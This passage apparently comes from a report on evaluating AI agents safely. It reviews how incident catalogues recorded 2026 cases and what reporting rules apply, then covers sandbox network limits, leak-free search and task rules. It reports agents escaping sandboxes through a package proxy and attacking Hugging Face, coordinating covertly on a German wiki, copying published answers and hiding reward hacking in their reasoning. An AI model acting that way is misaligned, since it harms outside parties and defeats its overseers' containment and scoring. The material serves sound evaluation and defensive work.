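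The entry's chronology starts in early July, so it leaves out the notes that agents left for each other in May. OpenAI's technical report puts that activity, the early-July crash of the package service, and the intrusion under separate headings. The entry also lists only OpenAI and Hugging Face as harmed, even though one of its 12 reports is about the Modal customer whose application the agents took over.

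The OECD's eight entries run from July 21 to September 6. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. Each new disclosure therefore tended to produce another entry.

The labels also changed. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) lists the harm as disruption of critical infrastructure. A week later, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) identified the system as ChatGPT and added human rights to the harms. Seven of the eight entries are labelled "incident". The exception, OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), is labelled a "hazard" on the grounds that there was "no indication of realized harm", although its summary describes breaches at Hugging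 Face and Modal.

How editors divide incidents into entries can also distort comparisons. The AI Incident Database has separate entries for Anthropic's evaluation incidents, including one for the malicious package and one for the internal research model. A count by company would therefore show more entries for Anthropic, from a handful of runs, than for OpenAI, from an attack by about 700 agents.

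A list of gamed specifications would have a different problem. It would include working out flags without attacking the target program, which is a clear example of gaming. Under a strict definition, though, it would omit the break-in, the most serious part of the affair, because the break-in did not raise the agents' scores. *Scheming in the wild* requires covert conduct, but the agents seldom reasoned about hiding from people. METR could easily grade the attack for overreach, but a single grade for the whole affair would hide the fact that a few agents refused to join.

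### The copied answer

If an agent passes by finding and submitting a published flag, newspapers are unlikely to report it, and there would be no victim to name in the AI Incident Database. The OECD counts violations of intellectual property rights as harm, but reading a solution that its author posted publicly is hardly a violation.

METR's catalogue includes cases that caused no harm, but it still leaves out most of the cheating METR found. METR judged more than 100 solutions to be cheating and listed only the 18 cases from its evaluations that seemed most interesting after a quick review.

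This omission matters to anyone comparing models. For instance, a search of the incident databases would find almost nothing about the copied fixes on SWE-Bench Pro. Only an evaluator's own audit records such cases run by run.

### Why the totals mislead

None of the public catalogues includes runs without an incident. In a 2026 conference presentation, the OECD team behind the monitor reported that incidents and hazards were increasing in number but stable relative to all AI news events. The relative rate is a better measure than the raw count, but it still measures news coverage, and agents could run ten times as often without producing ten times as many stories.

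News value also affects which cases get attention. The AI Incident Database has three reports under its entry for 53 reported instances of OpenAI agents posting ChatGPT users' images to outside hosts, compared with 16 under its entry for Anthropic's internal research model.

Catalogues depend heavily on what developers choose to disclose. Of the 24 cases METR took from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes with its models) and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's models may misbehave more, or Anthropic may document more of their misbehavior. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

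OpenAI had not disclosed one such case. In May 2026, agents doing timed web-retrieval tasks found they could write to DSEwiki, a German-language programming site, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026). Their environment was supposed to give them read-only access to the internet. They used the site as a message board and kept posting after its administrator started deleting their pages.

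SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by the agents on a wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the edit history and published their findings on September 4. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour. No public catalogue could include the case until people outside OpenAI investigated. The case is more relevant to most research agents than the Hugging Face attack because these agents were doing ordinary web research and had not been told to attack anything.

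The monitor then gave two wrong dates on the same day. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) puts the start in May 2023, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) puts the takeover in spring 2024. Automatic classification is known to produce errors like these. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) warns that language models occasionally invent details and that their ratings can cluster in a narrow part of the scale. MIT uses them anyway because people can't keep up with the volume of reports.

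Labels cause problems even when the facts are right, because they often combine what happened, how it happened and why. "Escaped and hacked a company to cheat on a test" describes a break-in, a route and a motive. OpenAI and the outside investigators disagree about the motive in the Hugging Face case. The route is wrong for Anthropic's agents, which did not escape because they were already online by mistake. OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) nevertheless describes models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic as all escaping controlled environments.

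### The minimum an entry needs

Each of these failures points to a field that would have prevented it or made it visible.

| Field | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| Whether the entry covers a run, an agent or a whole affair, with links to related entries | One attack appears once in one catalogue and eight times in another |
| When the behaviour began, when somebody noticed it and when the public learned of it | The monitor misdated the wiki posts by two and three years |
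| Number of comparable runs, including uneventful ones | Nobody can turn the counts into rates |
| Model, harness, tool reach, written rules, and whether the task was solvable | "Escape" covers both breaking out and being online by mistake |
| What the agent did, based on its tool calls | Headlines substitute a motive for the actions |
| Effect on the score and effect on outsiders, recorded separately, with "none" allowed | Copied answers disappear |
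| Motive, blank unless there is evidence, with the name of whoever judged it | OpenAI and the outside investigators disagree |
| Who found the case, who checked it and what the developer withheld | Open developers look worse than secretive ones |

CAISI's audit provides enough detail to fill in most of these fields, but not the motive, for the Cybench flags that agents found online. The entry would cover four runs, or 0.3% of the transcripts. In each run, the agent found a flag or walkthrough on the web and got a pass it hadn't earned. The runs had no effect on outsiders.

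The OECD has a common reporting framework, written by Perset, Aranda and Rispal. The monitor uses some of its fields, such as country, industry and affected stakeholders. These fields suit an event with a victim, but they are little help in recording an inflated score.

Some of the evidence for an entry can't go into a public catalogue, since transcripts may contain private data or working attacks. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) makes separate recommendations for what a report should include and what developers should keep for investigators who ask for it. A catalogue could therefore publish the eight fields while the developer keeps the full transcript.

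Cataloguers also have to decide how minor a case they will include. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, including how they handle near misses and combine mandatory thresholds with voluntary channels. A report of a copied answer would suit a voluntary channel, because it reveals a gap in a test before that gap has harmed anyone.

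### Official reporting

Mandatory reporting could reduce the dependence on voluntary disclosure. The EU's AI Act requires developers to report "serious incidents", and California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". Two members of Congress introduced a federal bill on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role at Hugging Face.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require a company to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning of it. Covered incidents include an AI system concealing its actions from a monitor, pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, or unintentionally causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing".

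Tom's Hardware concludes that an event identical to the Hugging Face breach would not appear to trigger the bill's emergency powers, and its reporting duty uses the same definition. This conclusion is debatable because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which doesn't seem to cover agents running commands on another company's servers. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and a company could say that the test was still under way.

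Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) says there is a second obstacle because the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and OpenAI had not released the model. The internal research model was unreleased, but GPT-5.6 Sol was already public.

Removing the testing exemption wouldn't necessarily have brought a warning in time. OpenAI's monitoring tool issued an alert about the package service on June 27. If that alert had started the 15-day reporting period, the report would have been due on July 12, a day after the agents got into Hugging Face. The bill also exempts non-public information in these reports from freedom-of-information laws, so that information might never reach the catalogues.

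At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, wants Congress to pass it before the new members take their seats in January. A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on AI developers. One of its sponsors had since proposed letting states keep stricter rules but had not published revised text.

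#### The EU inquiries

The European Commission already has enforcement powers, and the Hugging Face and Anthropic cases are the first test of how far those powers extend. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the inquiries in October. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) recounts that both companies had volunteered documents, but the Commission's AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. In its first round of requests to developers, the AI Office asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

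On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or January, according to Stanciuc (2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of December 6, the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It also wants to know whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU. A company that broke the rules could be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales.

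The AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers both cases because they happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could instead count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption seems harder to claim for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling, than for the unreleased model that ran most of the agents.

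## Limiting what an agent can reach

Reporting laws apply after an agent has reached something it shouldn't have. Evaluators can also limit its access beforehand by restricting its network connection or controlling the data it can find. Every restriction leaves some shortcuts open, and most also remove something that an agent doing the task as intended would have used.

### No network

The simplest restriction is to give the sandbox no route to any outside machine. The agent then can't look up a published flag, download a later release of the code it is fixing, or attack somebody else's servers. CAISI adopted this policy for all its coding evaluations after its audit.

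Restricting web access doesn't remove shortcuts inside the sandbox. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents found the reference solution mostly in project history that was already in the sandbox, so evaluators also need to remove old files and histories that reveal answers. An offline agent can still reproduce an answer from its training data or tamper with the scorer.

The agent can also no longer install software, so evaluators have to predict what it will need. This is fairly easy for an old bug in a known project and much harder for an open-ended task.

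Evaluators who choose different settings can publish scores that aren't comparable. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without. The benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify a preferred set-up, and CAISI discovered the difference by reading transcripts the others had posted. CAISI now wants benchmark developers to state what access an agent should have.

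### Allowlists

An allowlist blocks every site except the ones the evaluator names. For its cyber evaluations, CAISI allows package installation and a set of named sites.

CAISI based this policy on how its agents had used the web, which was most often to install additional software. On security tasks, they also read documentation and "cheat sheets" for programs and programming languages, and in cryptography challenges they used FactorDB, a database of factored numbers. Human competitors use these resources too, so testing an agent without them could underestimate its ability. CAISI weighed the frequency and benefit of legitimate web use against the frequency and effect of unwanted use. It plans to keep monitoring which sites agents try to reach, in case the policy needs to change.

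An allowlist blocks walkthroughs on sites the evaluator has never heard of. Its remaining gaps depend on which sites it permits. A public package registry usually offers a project's latest release, which includes the fix for an old bug, so CAISI's cyber policy would be a poor fit for SWE-bench Verified. A registry that accepts uploads also lets an agent affect outsiders, as Mythos 5 did when it published a malicious package on PyPI. Evaluators therefore need to limit what an agent can do on each site as well as which sites it can visit.

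Allowlists make tasks less realistic, because an agent can't use a good source that nobody thought to list. Finding such sources is much of the skill in web research, so allowlists suit security tasks better than research tasks.

### Blocklists

A blocklist leaves the web open except for named sites. Of the ways to limit access, it keeps the evaluation most realistic, but it prevents only the leaks that the evaluator already knows about. In *PaperBench*, the blocklist was a rule that the network did not enforce. Blocking the listed pages at the network level would have stopped agents from opening them, but not from opening unlisted copies.

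Some tests need a blocklist. *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) sets agents 89 research tasks, about a quarter of which ask them to reproduce an analysis that is already online. Sources include Epoch AI's data on AI models and reports from the consultancy Deloitte. The evaluators block the original source and check whether the agent can reach the same conclusion independently. A news story that quotes the original would defeat the block, so someone has to search for such stories too.

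### Local package stores

A local package store holds software on the evaluator's own network, so agents can install packages without visiting a public registry. The store can be a complete copy of the registry, downloaded in advance, which works without internet access. It can also be a pass-through store, which must be online because it fetches packages from the internet when agents request them.

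OpenAI used a pass-through store, which fetched packages from the internet on request, so nobody had to predict which ones the agents would want. But the agents also got it to send other internet requests for them. A complete copy of the packages would have prevented this because it doesn't connect to the internet.

A copy of a package repository can still contain the fix for an old bug. Evaluators can prevent this by leaving out the project under test or by freezing the whole copy at the date of the bug report. They should also prevent agents from writing to the copy. However, some packages will be missing or out of date, and an agent may fail a task because it lacks a tool that any programmer could download in a minute.

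### Fixed document collections

Evaluators of web research agents can replace the live web with a fixed set of documents. *BrowseComp-Plus* does this for BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions about obscure facts, with 100,195 documents and a search tool that the evaluator chooses. Every agent then searches the same documents with the same tool, and none can find answers posted online during the experiment.

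BrowseComp supplies 1,266 questions and answers but doesn't list the pages that support them. To find those pages, the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and told it to search for evidence. It returned nothing usable for 124 questions, and for another 137 the researchers couldn't download every page it cited. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking the rest, marking the passage that supported each clue and searching for replacements where the evidence was inadequate. After this, 830 questions remained, or about two-thirds. The removed questions were probably harder than average, since both a model and a person had trouble documenting many of the answers.

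Each remaining question has about six documents with evidence. To make these documents harder to find, the researchers split each question into about seven simpler searches and added pages from the Google results. A collection built from live searches could pick up copies of the test, so its builders need to check for them.

The documents contain what an agent needs. GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly when it was given all the evidence for each one, and 14.6% when it had to search by keyword. Most of the difficulty is therefore in finding the evidence.

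An agent's score on a fixed collection depends heavily on its search tool. GPT-5 scored 55.9% with a keyword search and 70.1% with a tool that matches text by meaning. That 14-point difference is larger than any effect of leaks on overall BrowseComp scores in Pang and colleagues' comparison. The 2026 version of *BrowseComp-Plus* reports that GPT-5 scored 59.9% with Google's search service on the live web. A fixed collection can therefore be easier or harder than the web, depending on the search tool.

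The size of the collection also affects the results. The researchers added educational web pages to make a collection of 9.8 million documents, which is nearly a hundred times larger than the original, though they describe it as about ten times larger. They tested two weak agents on it. The accuracy of one, Qwen3-32B, fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with the meaning-based search and rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with the keyword search. The meaning-based search still did better, which the researchers take as evidence that their small collection is big enough. But its lead shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7, so a small collection seems more useful for ranking search tools than for predicting how well they would do at web scale.

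*CORE* (2026) tests agents on two larger successors. One has 232 questions and about 6.1 million Wikipedia articles from a November 2023 snapshot. The other pairs *BrowseComp-Plus* questions with ClimbMix, a web collection of 400 billion tokens, which makes the search more realistic because nobody picked its documents to suit the questions.

None of these collections can remove what a model memorised in training.

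### Date filters

Researchers who want a larger and more natural set of pages often keep the live web and ask the search engine for only pages from before a certain date. Forecasting tests, in which an agent predicts an event whose outcome the evaluators already know, have relied heavily on this date filter. The agent is supposed to use only information from before the event, but if a later page gets through the filter, it can look up the outcome.

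*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) collected examples of date filters failing. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. They retrieved about 100 pages for each of 393 resolved questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site, with the date filter set to the day the question opened. A language model then rated how much each page revealed about the answer.

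| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with later information | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one major leak | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page that revealed the answer | 41% | 55% |

The later information got through in four ways:

- Updated pages: a missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
- Sidebars: an article from 2016 displayed a link about a missile launch in December 2023.
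- Wrong dates: a page marked as last updated in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- Missing events: a timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 without listing a war, so a reader could infer that there hadn't been one.

Older questions had more leaks because the pages had more time to change. About 46% of the pages Google returned for 2021 questions contained later information, compared with 27% for 2025 questions.

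El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect of leaks on forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% gives a score of 0.25. The model scored 0.242 with leak-free pages and 0.108 with pages that contained major leaks.

That comparison exaggerates the effect on a typical test. It covers only 93 questions, all of which had at least one page that revealed the answer, and the model saw the leaking pages without the many harmless ones that a search would also return. If the same improvement applied only to the 41% of questions with a revealed answer, it would lower the average score by about 0.05. More worryingly, the model did barely better with leak-free pages than with no pages, where it scored 0.244, so nearly all the apparent benefit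 of searching in this set-up came from leaks.

### Filtering the live web

A stricter approach is to check every page before the agent sees it. In *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) have a language model read each search result and remove anything that postdates the question or reveals the answer. They explain that a single date per page is not enough because, for example, a page of historical share prices can have an old address but a table that runs up to the present, including the day the agent is supposed to be predicting.

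With the filter on, five models' scores on 61 questions fell by 25 to 37 points on a 100-point scale. GPT-5.4, for example, went from 64.4 to 33.1. Leaks probably account for most of the fall, but the filter also removes some legitimate pages. It has access to the correct answer, so it can misclassify an accurate prediction as a leak. In one case it removed a forecast of award nominations published two days before the announcement.

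*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) criticises that design and offers an alternative called FABENCH. Its reviewer model is given neither the question nor the answer and judges only whether a page's text was public before the cutoff. If the timing is unclear, it withholds the whole page. In the runs that used only this screened web search, it withheld 16% of about 303,000 pages.

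Some leaks still get past the reviewer. Wang and colleagues had it check 3,087 pages again with more reasoning effort, and it found later information in 14 that it had previously passed. If that sample was typical, around 1,400 leaking pages reached the agents over some 2,300 forecasts. Many of those pages probably had nothing to do with the question being forecast. The second check used the same model, so it could have repeated the first check's mistakes.

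### Frozen copies of the web

A frozen copy avoids this problem because evaluators save the pages in advance. *Deep Research Bench* uses one called RetroSearch. The median number of saved pages per task ranges from about 10,000 for checking a claim to 111,000 for gathering evidence on a question. Bosse and colleagues wanted to isolate the tasks from the live web and also keep their difficulty stable, since a task gets easier when somebody publishes an analysis that answers it. They report that agents using the frozen copy did about as well as agents on the live web.

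The order of search results can leak information about later events even when the pages themselves don't. RetroSearch orders its saved pages by Google's current ranking, so a page that became prominent because of a later event can appear near the top and hint at what happened. FABENCH's archive ranks pages using only text from before the cutoff, so the same search always gives the same results.

*FutureSim* (2026) gives agents access to a similar archive of 7.36 million news articles, one simulated day at a time. It turned off web search and other ways of fetching pages after a search service's date filter proved unreliable. FutureSearch, which built RetroSearch, has also released Bench to the Future 3, with 2,386 resolved questions and a frozen collection of web pages.

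FABENCH ran eight models with and without a frozen copy, so it gives the best measure of how much using one lowers performance. It scores them on a 100-point version of the Brier score, on which always guessing 50% earns 50 points.

| Model | No search | Archive only | Screened web only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.3 | 57.6 | 58.3 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.8 | 57.2 | 58.5 | 58.0 |
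| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 57.4 | 57.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 51.4 | 56.4 | 57.8 | 57.2 |

The archive alone gave the models about four-fifths of the benefit of using both sources. All eight did slightly better with the screened web than with the archive. The web may have had useful pages that the archive lacked, or a few leaks may have got past the reviewer, but the scores don't show which.

The archive's gaps were concentrated in technology, health and culture. In those subjects, the average gain from search was between 1.7 and 3.5 points with the archive alone, and between 4.0 and 6.3 points with the web added. Wang and colleagues suggest that the decisive facts were often on company and regulator websites, which a news archive may not include.

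An agent limited to an archive can still answer from what it memorized in training, as it can with a fixed collection. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) adds that telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date doesn't work, because models can't reliably judge when they learned something. The safest approach is to ask only about events after the model's training ended, which means writing new questions for each generation of models.

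### Access-controlled answer sets

Evaluators can also keep the answers off the public web. Bosse and colleagues publish eight sample tasks and withhold the rest. CAISI suggests that developers share solutions only on request or make them harder to copy automatically. Keeping answers off the public web protects against both search-time contamination and training on the answers, and the evaluation stays just as realistic because the agent can still use the whole web.

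Keeping tasks private makes a test harder for outsiders to check. CAISI recommends publishing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks, which would let others look for errors while the remaining tasks stay private.

Access controls are weaker than they look when an agent is good at hacking. The agents in the Hugging Face attack obtained private benchmark data despite such controls. Withholding answers can give a determined agent a reason to break in. It also doesn't help with tasks based on public history, such as old bugs whose fixes were public before anyone wrote the test.

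### Lessons from the 2026 incidents

The Hugging Face attack started in sandboxes with no direct internet connection. An agent can reach every service its sandbox can contact, and whatever those services can contact. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls this indirect access "transitive", and the company now bars high-risk work from both direct and transitive internet access. Agents doing that work can use only a cached internet service, and only for specific purposes. OpenAI can approve other research to use the service case by case, including to fetch live pages.

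OpenAI also put a second, independent set of network controls outside the sandbox, so that one failure doesn't expose everything. It is isolating, restricting or replacing the helper services that agents can still reach. It has added controls meant to stop a compromised machine from changing its own network limits.

#### Test what the prompt says

Anthropic wrongly told its agents in their prompts that they were offline. It concluded that somebody should have checked every path to the internet before the evaluations began. Trying to connect from inside the sandbox would have revealed the mistake.

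Partial limits also need testing. The OpenAI agents that took over a German wiki were supposed to have read-only access to the internet, but they posted thousands of messages. An evaluator who relies on read-only access needs to check this by trying to write something.

Passing a test doesn't prove that a sandbox is secure, however. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox, but agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws. The company now plans to have its models attack its research environments continuously, which should find more flaws than a single check but can't show that none are left.

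#### Hold vendors to the same standard

The mistake came from a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner Irregular, which supplied the environments. Anthropic now says that vendors' systems need the same monitoring and hardening as its own, and has promised more rigorous checks. A developer that buys a test should get the network limits in writing and then check them itself, because the agents will run on its models.

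#### Separate the runs

Agents in different runs found each other through OpenAI's package store, the German wiki and, in AISI's case, GitHub. They passed on answers, logins and working methods. This breaks containment, and it also makes the statistics unreliable because a run that starts with another run's notes isn't an independent attempt.

Evaluators can give each run its own login, prevent agents from writing to shared services, and erase everything between runs. Erasing alone isn't enough. After OpenAI wiped the first message board, agents soon created another. On the open web, agents can use any site that accepts posts as a message board, so the only reliable solution is to prevent them from posting.

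#### Justify each connection

In response to its incident, AISI now requires internet access to be "actively justified rather than a default". It already had detailed network controls in its other evaluations and is adding them to its simulated networks. AISI says it had judged the risk of open access acceptable with earlier models and didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. A justification for one model therefore shouldn't carry over automatically to the next.

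### The case for leaving the web on

AISI allowed open access because it tests models to find out how much damage they could do, and a human attacker would have the internet. If its agents lack tools that an attacker could freely download, AISI may underestimate how dangerous a model is, and the developer may release it with safeguards that are too weak. CAISI also accepts that full access is sometimes necessary, or the most realistic way to measure a model's full capabilities.

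Looking things up can also be part of the ability being tested. An attacker who finds a published method and adapts it to a new target has done something dangerous, even if someone else invented the method. An evaluator who treats every lookup as cheating would miss this danger.

Restrictions can also change how models compare. Without search, Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first of the eight models in FABENCH and Kimi K3 ranked seventh. With both sources available, they ranked fourth and fifth, only 0.3 points apart. The models that read the most pages gained the most, so a test without search would understate the performance of the models that use it best.

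Cutting off an agent's web access may encourage some of the behaviour it is meant to prevent, because an agent that can't download a manual, for example, has more reason to look for a way around its restrictions. OpenAI found that its models were especially likely to probe their surroundings during training when they lacked tools or internet access they expected to have.

These are good reasons to keep some access, but weaker reasons to leave everything open. Most of the legitimate uses CAISI saw were package installations, which a local store can handle, and the archive in FABENCH preserved most of the value of searching. Those findings come from ordinary security exercises and forecasting, so they may underestimate what an agent would lose without open access in a long attack on a realistic network. Open access can also make an agent look more dangerous than it is, because the agent can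 find a flag from an old competition online, while a real target's secrets usually aren't there.

The two errors also affect different people. An evaluator can partly correct for a test that understates a model, for example by applying a safety margin or by adding tools to the sandbox and rerunning the test. When an agent with open access goes wrong, it affects people who never agreed to take part, such as the maintainer AISI's agent tried to deceive.

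Where it is safe, evaluators can run the same tasks with and without web access and publish both scores. For hacking tests, they can simulate the outside world, as AISI did when it reran its evaluation. A simulation is less realistic than the internet, but an agent that misbehaves in it can't hurt anyone.

### Matching the limits to the test

Forecasting tests are the easiest case, because the answers don't exist yet and so can't leak, even with open web access. But evaluators may wait weeks or months for a result. For other tests, the right limits depend on where the answers are and what an agent would need to do the task honestly.

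| Type of test | Suitable limits | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing old bugs | No network; software installed in advance; later project history removed | Memorised fixes; tampering with tests |
| Capture-the-flag tasks | Complete local package store; a few named reference sites, read-only | Answers on the named sites or left in the sandbox |
| Attacks on realistic networks | Simulated internet; live sites only with a specific justification | Flaws in the sandbox and its helper services |
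| Reproducing a paper | Blocklist enforced by the network; local package store | Copies of the code at unlisted addresses |
| Training a model | Local store of approved models and data, without finished models or test questions | Mislabelled or overlapping data; exploiting the scorer |
| Comparing models at web research | Fixed document collection; same search tool for all | Memorised answers; leaked pages in the collection |
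| Comparing complete web-research products | Live web with a blocklist; private answers; a record of every source | Unknown copies; changes in the web between runs |
| Forecasting past events | Dated archive; only events after the model's training ended | Gaps in coverage; misdated pages |
| Forecasting future events | Live web, read-only | Other runs' forecasts, if anyone posts them |

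## Task rules, solvable tasks and monitoring

An agent can exploit the scorer or a badly designed task even in a well-sealed sandbox. Evaluators can make this less likely by changing the agent's instructions, fixing the task, or reviewing what the agent does.

### Writing rules that fit the test

After its audit, CAISI rewrote the prompt for CVE-Bench, where agents attack a server through a specified software flaw. The old prompt limited agents to the information, files and machines that came with the task, and warned that they would fail if they looked up more about the flaw. This was too broad because it also stopped agents from downloading the program's source code, which human researchers often do. The new prompt allows agents to download the source code but still bans looking up analyses of the flaw or code that exploits it.

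CAISI's old prompt also did not require agents to use the specified flaw to produce the requested effect on the server, so some agents just overwhelmed the server with traffic. The new prompt requires agents to use the flaw and warns that causing the effect in some other way will end the task but count as a failure.

CAISI recommends that evaluators state every rule they intend to enforce and no others. If a rule is ambiguous, the benchmark partly measures how each model interprets it, and a model that reads it strictly may score lower than an equally skilled one that doesn't. Clearer rules also reduced false alarms from CAISI's transcript reviewers.

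Anthropic now asks its evaluation partners to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about the environment. An instruction to stay offline still applies if somebody misconfigures the network, whereas a claim that the agent is offline becomes false and gives the agent a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise.

### What instructions achieve on their own

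In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. Its later replays support this for Opus 4.7, which never attacked the real company's site when the operator added an explicit note.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had an explicit rule about how to attack, but not about which systems to avoid. According to Wijk and colleagues, their instructions limited them to the specified vulnerability and stated that any other approach would fail. The agents discussed this restriction at length and put enormous effort into getting around it.

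Most experiments that vary the instructions have found that telling agents not to game the task reduces gaming but doesn't eliminate it. In *BAITBENCH*, half the runs included a prompt telling the agent not to rely on strategies that would limit how well its solution generalised. Judges classified 57% of submissions overall as reward hacking, and the prompt lowered the rate by only about 6 percentage points. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* tested stronger wording in three puzzle games. Some prompts gave only the rules, some told the agent to follow them, and some explicitly banned hacking and unintended behaviour. All five models hacked less as the wording became stricter, but the explicit ban did not eliminate hacking.

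These instructions were general, so the agent had to decide what counted as a hack. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues got a larger effect in some settings by naming the exact exploit, but designers can name only the exploits they already know about.

Instructions are also less effective when training rewards a model for ignoring them. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trained four models on coding tasks, with prompts that ranged from requesting reward hacking to prohibiting it. The prohibitions delayed and reduced reward hacking but did not prevent it, and the models' written reasoning often hid or disguised it. The prompts also described the available hacks, so the models didn't have to discover them. The experiment is therefore better evidence that rewards can lead a model to break a rule than of how often this happens in ordinary training.

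#### OpenAI's production set-up

OpenAI reports a much larger effect from changing the instructions and the harness together. After the attack on Hugging Face, it built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI found that the rate can be more than 100 times lower with the harness and system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any user request) from its products than with the shorter, more generic prompts it uses to evaluate research models.

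OpenAI describes these experiments as preliminary. It doesn't give the rates or the number of runs, so the fall could be from 50% to 0.5% or from 1% to 0.01%. It changed the harness and the prompt together, so it is impossible to tell how much the instructions contributed. It also names the ChatGPT harness in some places and the Codex harness in another.

OpenAI doesn't identify the model it tested either. It told Wijk and colleagues that the research model behind most of the attack was no longer available to its own researchers, so the test may have used a different model.

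A hundredfold reduction would still leave some risk in a test this large. About 700 agents took part in the attack, and a hundredth of that is seven. Seven agents would have had far less help from each other, but one agent found the Hugging Face logins and posted them for the rest.

Product instructions may also make a model more cautious about legitimate attacks on its target. An evaluator who uses these instructions should check whether the model's score on the intended task also falls.

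### Checking that a task can be solved

Anthropic now asks partners who test its unreleased models for hacking skill to confirm that every challenge is solvable in principle. AISI is adding similar checks. A solvable task gives the agent a reason to keep working on it, but honest work can never pass an impossible one, so even a very unlikely shortcut offers a better chance of passing.

Evaluators can catch many broken tasks by running a known solution in the same environment the agent will use, but this would have missed some of the faults behind the 2026 incidents. AISI's task was solvable, but a misconfigured prompt led some agents to believe it wasn't, and running a solution doesn't test the prompt. One of Anthropic's targets worked at first but shut down after 24 hours. Evaluators therefore also need to check the instructions and keep checking the target during long runs.

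Some tasks have no known solution that can be run to confirm they are solvable. Agents discussed the ExploitGym tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved far more than the others on their message board. OpenAI could have removed these tasks, but some are probably just very hard, and those are the most likely to show that a new model has improved. A reasonable compromise would be to run the unsolved tasks separately, with smaller reasoning budgets and closer monitoring.

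Faulty tasks do more lasting damage in training, where a successful shortcut earns a reward and the model can learn to repeat it. In April 2026, Anthropic froze its training tasks for about a month because it had been producing them faster than its systems could vet them. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use for problems such as broken set-ups and exploitable scoring, and reinstated them only after fixing them. But in some cases, human reviewers dismissed valid warnings from the automated system as false alarms, and the faulty tasks stayed in training.

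### A permitted way to stop

Some broken tasks will get past these checks, so agents also need an acceptable way to give up. Anthropic's research model, for example, stopped promptly in the replays where it had that option.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* gives a good example of a prompt for coding tasks. If a test contradicts the specification, the prompt tells the agent to follow the specification, leave the test failing and explain the conflict. It also says that reporting the conflict is an acceptable outcome, which gives the agent an alternative to cheating.

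OpenAI is trying to train this behaviour by expanding its use of graders that reward a model for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. If the reward for reporting a broken task is too large, an agent can score higher by giving up than by trying. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 35% chance that its task is broken, and that it has a 20% chance of solving the task if it isn't. An honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.65 × 0.2 = 0.13. If correctly reporting a broken task earns full marks, immediately reporting the task as broken has an expected reward of 0.35.

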